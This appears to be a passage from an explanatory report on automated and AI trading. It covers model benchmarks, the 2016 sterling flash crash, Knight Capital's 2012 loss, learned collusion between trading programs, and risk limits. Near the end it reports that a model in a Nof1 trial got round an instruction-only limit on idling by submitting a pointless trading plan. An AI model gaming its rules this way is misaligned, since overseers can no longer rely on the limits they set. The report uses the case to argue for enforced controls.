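T.J. also gave several leading models the same 416 situations from real trading and found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of their decisions. This suggests that a more capable model won't automatically be a better trader, although short-term price movements could have hidden a real difference between the models.

A coordinator also needs several abilities that don't always go together. *LiveMACE* (2026) tested five models for about 30 days in April and May 2026, using live prices and simulated money. GPT-5.4 scored highest on using tools (0.89 out of 1), but only 0.63 on following rules and 0.27 on working with other agents. Gemini-3.1-Pro was best at following rules and worst at using its memory.

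### Testing the parts and the whole

None of these results shows whether a general model joined to a specialised trading program does better than either alone. The tests compare models or agent designs with one another, mostly in shares and cryptocurrencies, and don't isolate what a specialised execution program contributes. A direct test could use currency orders like the one for the Spanish factory, with three arrangements:

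| Arrangement | What decides how much to buy | What places the small orders |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | A fixed rule that copies the invoice | Execution algorithm |
| Model alone | General model | General model |
| Both together | General model | Execution algorithm |

Most of the orders would be routine. The rest would each involve a problem, such as an email from the seller cancelling the deal or a contract and invoice that gave different amounts. Researchers would measure the cost of each trade and check whether the firm ended up with the right amount of currency.

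As with the algorithm wheel, detecting a $5,000 difference in cost would take about 460 orders for each arrangement. Researchers could reduce this number by splitting every order into three equal parts and trading them at the same time, so that all three arrangements faced the same market. The parts would have to be small enough not to affect one another's prices. Comparing how the arrangements handle cancelled deals would take far fewer cases. If the program alone handled none of 20 correctly and the combination handled 16, the difference would be obvious.

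Combining the general model with the trading algorithm would be useful if the combined system traded as cheaply as the algorithm and handled surprises as well as the model. That result would support using a general model to run a library of narrow systems, but not the claim that narrow systems can produce general ability.

### The fall of the pound in 2016

A combination can also fail in ways that its parts would not fail alone. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) reconstructs the main events:

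- **00:07:03:** Heavy selling begins. In eight seconds the pound falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494, but trading remains orderly.
- **00:07:15:** The Chicago futures exchange automatically pauses trading in pound futures for ten seconds. In the main currency market, the gap between buying and selling prices widens sharply.
- **00:07:34:** The pound reaches $1.20. On several platforms, no orders to buy pounds remain.
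- **00:07:41:** The pound trades at $1.1491.
- **About 00:20:** The price settles about 2.2% below its starting level.

BIS found no single cause for the first sales, but identified several automatic reactions that probably made the fall worse. Dealers with positions in currency options had to sell pounds as the price fell, to limit their risk. Some investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price drops to a chosen level. Market-making programs offered worse prices or stopped trading. Some relied on prices from the futures exchange, so its pause probably made it harder for them to keep trading.

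Each of these reactions protected the firm or exchange that used it, but together they fed the fall. Suppose the price drops by *a* cents for every £100 million sold, and each cent of that drop forces investors and dealers to sell another *b* hundred million pounds. An initial sale of *S* then leads to total sales of:

$$S + abS + (ab)^2S + \dots = \frac{S}{1-ab} \qquad \text{if } ab < 1$$

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 2.5, then *ab* is 0.5 and total sales are twice the initial sale. If half the market-makers then leave and each sale moves the price twice as far, *a* rises to 0.4 and *ab* to 1, so the selling continues until nobody else has to sell.

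BIS's figures fit this account. Data from 12 large dealers suggest that the fall could have forced up to £3.5 billion of sales, while the two main venues handled just over £2 billion in the ten minutes around it. Potential forced sales levelled off near the lowest price, which may have helped to end the fall. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, which draws on data the UK's Financial Conduct Authority obtained later, reports that banks and other dealers amplified the fall by leaving the market.

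A general model in charge might not have helped, because at Alpha Arena's pace of one decision every two or three minutes, it could have missed the entire fall. Software that has to react within seconds needs its own simple limits.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, when a router began sending orders that nobody wanted. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure back nine years:

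1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal for switching on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
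4. On 1 August the eighth server received orders with that signal and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept trading after each order was complete.

The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its losses came to about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

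Other parts of the company had information that could have stopped the router. One part of Knight's system detected that the customer orders were complete but didn't send this information to the router. Before the market opened, another system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but staff didn't usually read messages of that type. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

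The pound fell because many working systems reacted to one another. Knight's failure also involved a broken component, but that component did no harm until another part of the system called it by mistake. A growing library would face the same danger, because it accumulates old components and changes how others call them. Testing each component only when it was added would not have caught Knight's error, because later changes caused it.

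### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs can harm other traders without malfunctioning. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two programs were given an asset's value and learned by trial and error how much of it to trade. The programs couldn't communicate, and each was set to maximise only its own profit. They still learned to trade less than they would have if competing, and both earned more as a result.

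An invented example shows why this pays. An asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and each unit that the programs buy raises the price by $1. The table shows the profit of program A:

| | B buys 3 units | B buys 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| A buys 3 units | $18 | $15 |
| A buys 4 units | $20 | $16 |

A earns more by buying 4 units whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both buy 4, each earns $16, but each would earn $18 if both bought 3.

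Dou and colleagues measured collusion on a scale where 0 means the profit from full competition and 1 means the profit of a perfect cartel:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_{\text{competition}}}{\pi_{\text{cartel}} - \pi_{\text{competition}}}$$

Here π is the average profit the programs actually made. In a market with little random trading, they scored about 0.75, and their profits were about 10% higher than under competition. In the example, a score of 0.75 would mean a profit of $17.50 each.

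In that market, the programs had learned to punish each other. If the price moved much further than usual, both traded aggressively for about two rounds before holding back again. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs colluded because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large trade did badly by chance, a program gave it a low score and stopped trying it, so it never corrected the score. If a large trade did well by chance, the program kept using it and eventually corrected the score. Both programs therefore became too cautious, which happened to raise their profits.

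In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and the Wharton paper describes programs that had no agreement or intent. His objection is stronger for the programs that were too cautious than for those that punished each other, since real cartels use punishment to enforce their agreements. Other traders lose money in both cases, whatever the behavior is called.

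The simulation doesn't show how common this is in real markets. Both programs used the same simple learning method with the same settings, and they needed at least 20 million rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second, that would take nearly eight months of non-stop trading.

General models could cause a related problem if many traders use the same one. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, as they were in Gode and Sunder's simulation with random bids. Suppose 100 agents each misjudge a price by about one cent. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be off by about a tenth of a cent. If they all use the same model and make the same error, the average will be off by the full cent.

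### Limits on automated trading

Firms and regulators mainly use four kinds of limit on trading software. The SEC's market access rule, which took effect in 2011, requires versions of most of them from brokers that connect to American stock markets. The SEC's order shows how each one failed at Knight:

| Limit | Purpose | What went wrong at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | Caps how much the firm can hold | The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it |
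| Pre-trade check | Blocks orders that are too large, badly priced or duplicated | Most checks came before the router, which created the bad orders |
| Kill switch | Stops a system that is behaving strangely | Staff had no procedure for stopping the router |
| Responsible person | Makes a named person answer for the controls | The chief executive signed a faulty certificate without noticing the error |

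Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule.

Such rules can cover a general agent because they don't depend on what produced an order. If an agent sends share orders through an American broker, the broker still has to check them. The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading apply whenever a computer decides the details of an order with little or no human involvement, and they require a kill switch.

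Coverage is much weaker for currencies, since both sets of rules generally leave out spot trading. In 2017 the BIS found that spot currency platforms had no duty to halt trading in a crisis and market-makers had no duty to keep offering prices. The industry has a voluntary code under which firms should control their algorithms and consider the disruption they might cause. Alpha Arena's first contest took place on a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange, where traders can send orders without a broker checking them.

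Existing limits also do not cover the reason for an order, so the firm's order for euros would pass every check even after the Spanish seller withdrew. A rule could require an agent to confirm the purpose of a large order before trading, but another system or a person would have to judge whether the agent's answer made sense.

A general agent may also find a way around a limit that exists only as an instruction. In one of Nof1's trials, a model was allowed to do nothing at most three times in a row. When it reached the limit, it submitted a new trading plan for no real reason and then went back to doing nothing. T.J. found that software settings affect agents more than written strategies do, which is another reason to enforce limits in separate code that the model can't change.

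But that code can cause trouble if many firms' limits take effect at once. After the fall of the pound, the BIS warned that market-makers might respond by making their systems withdraw even sooner. That would make each firm safer but could make the next fall worse.
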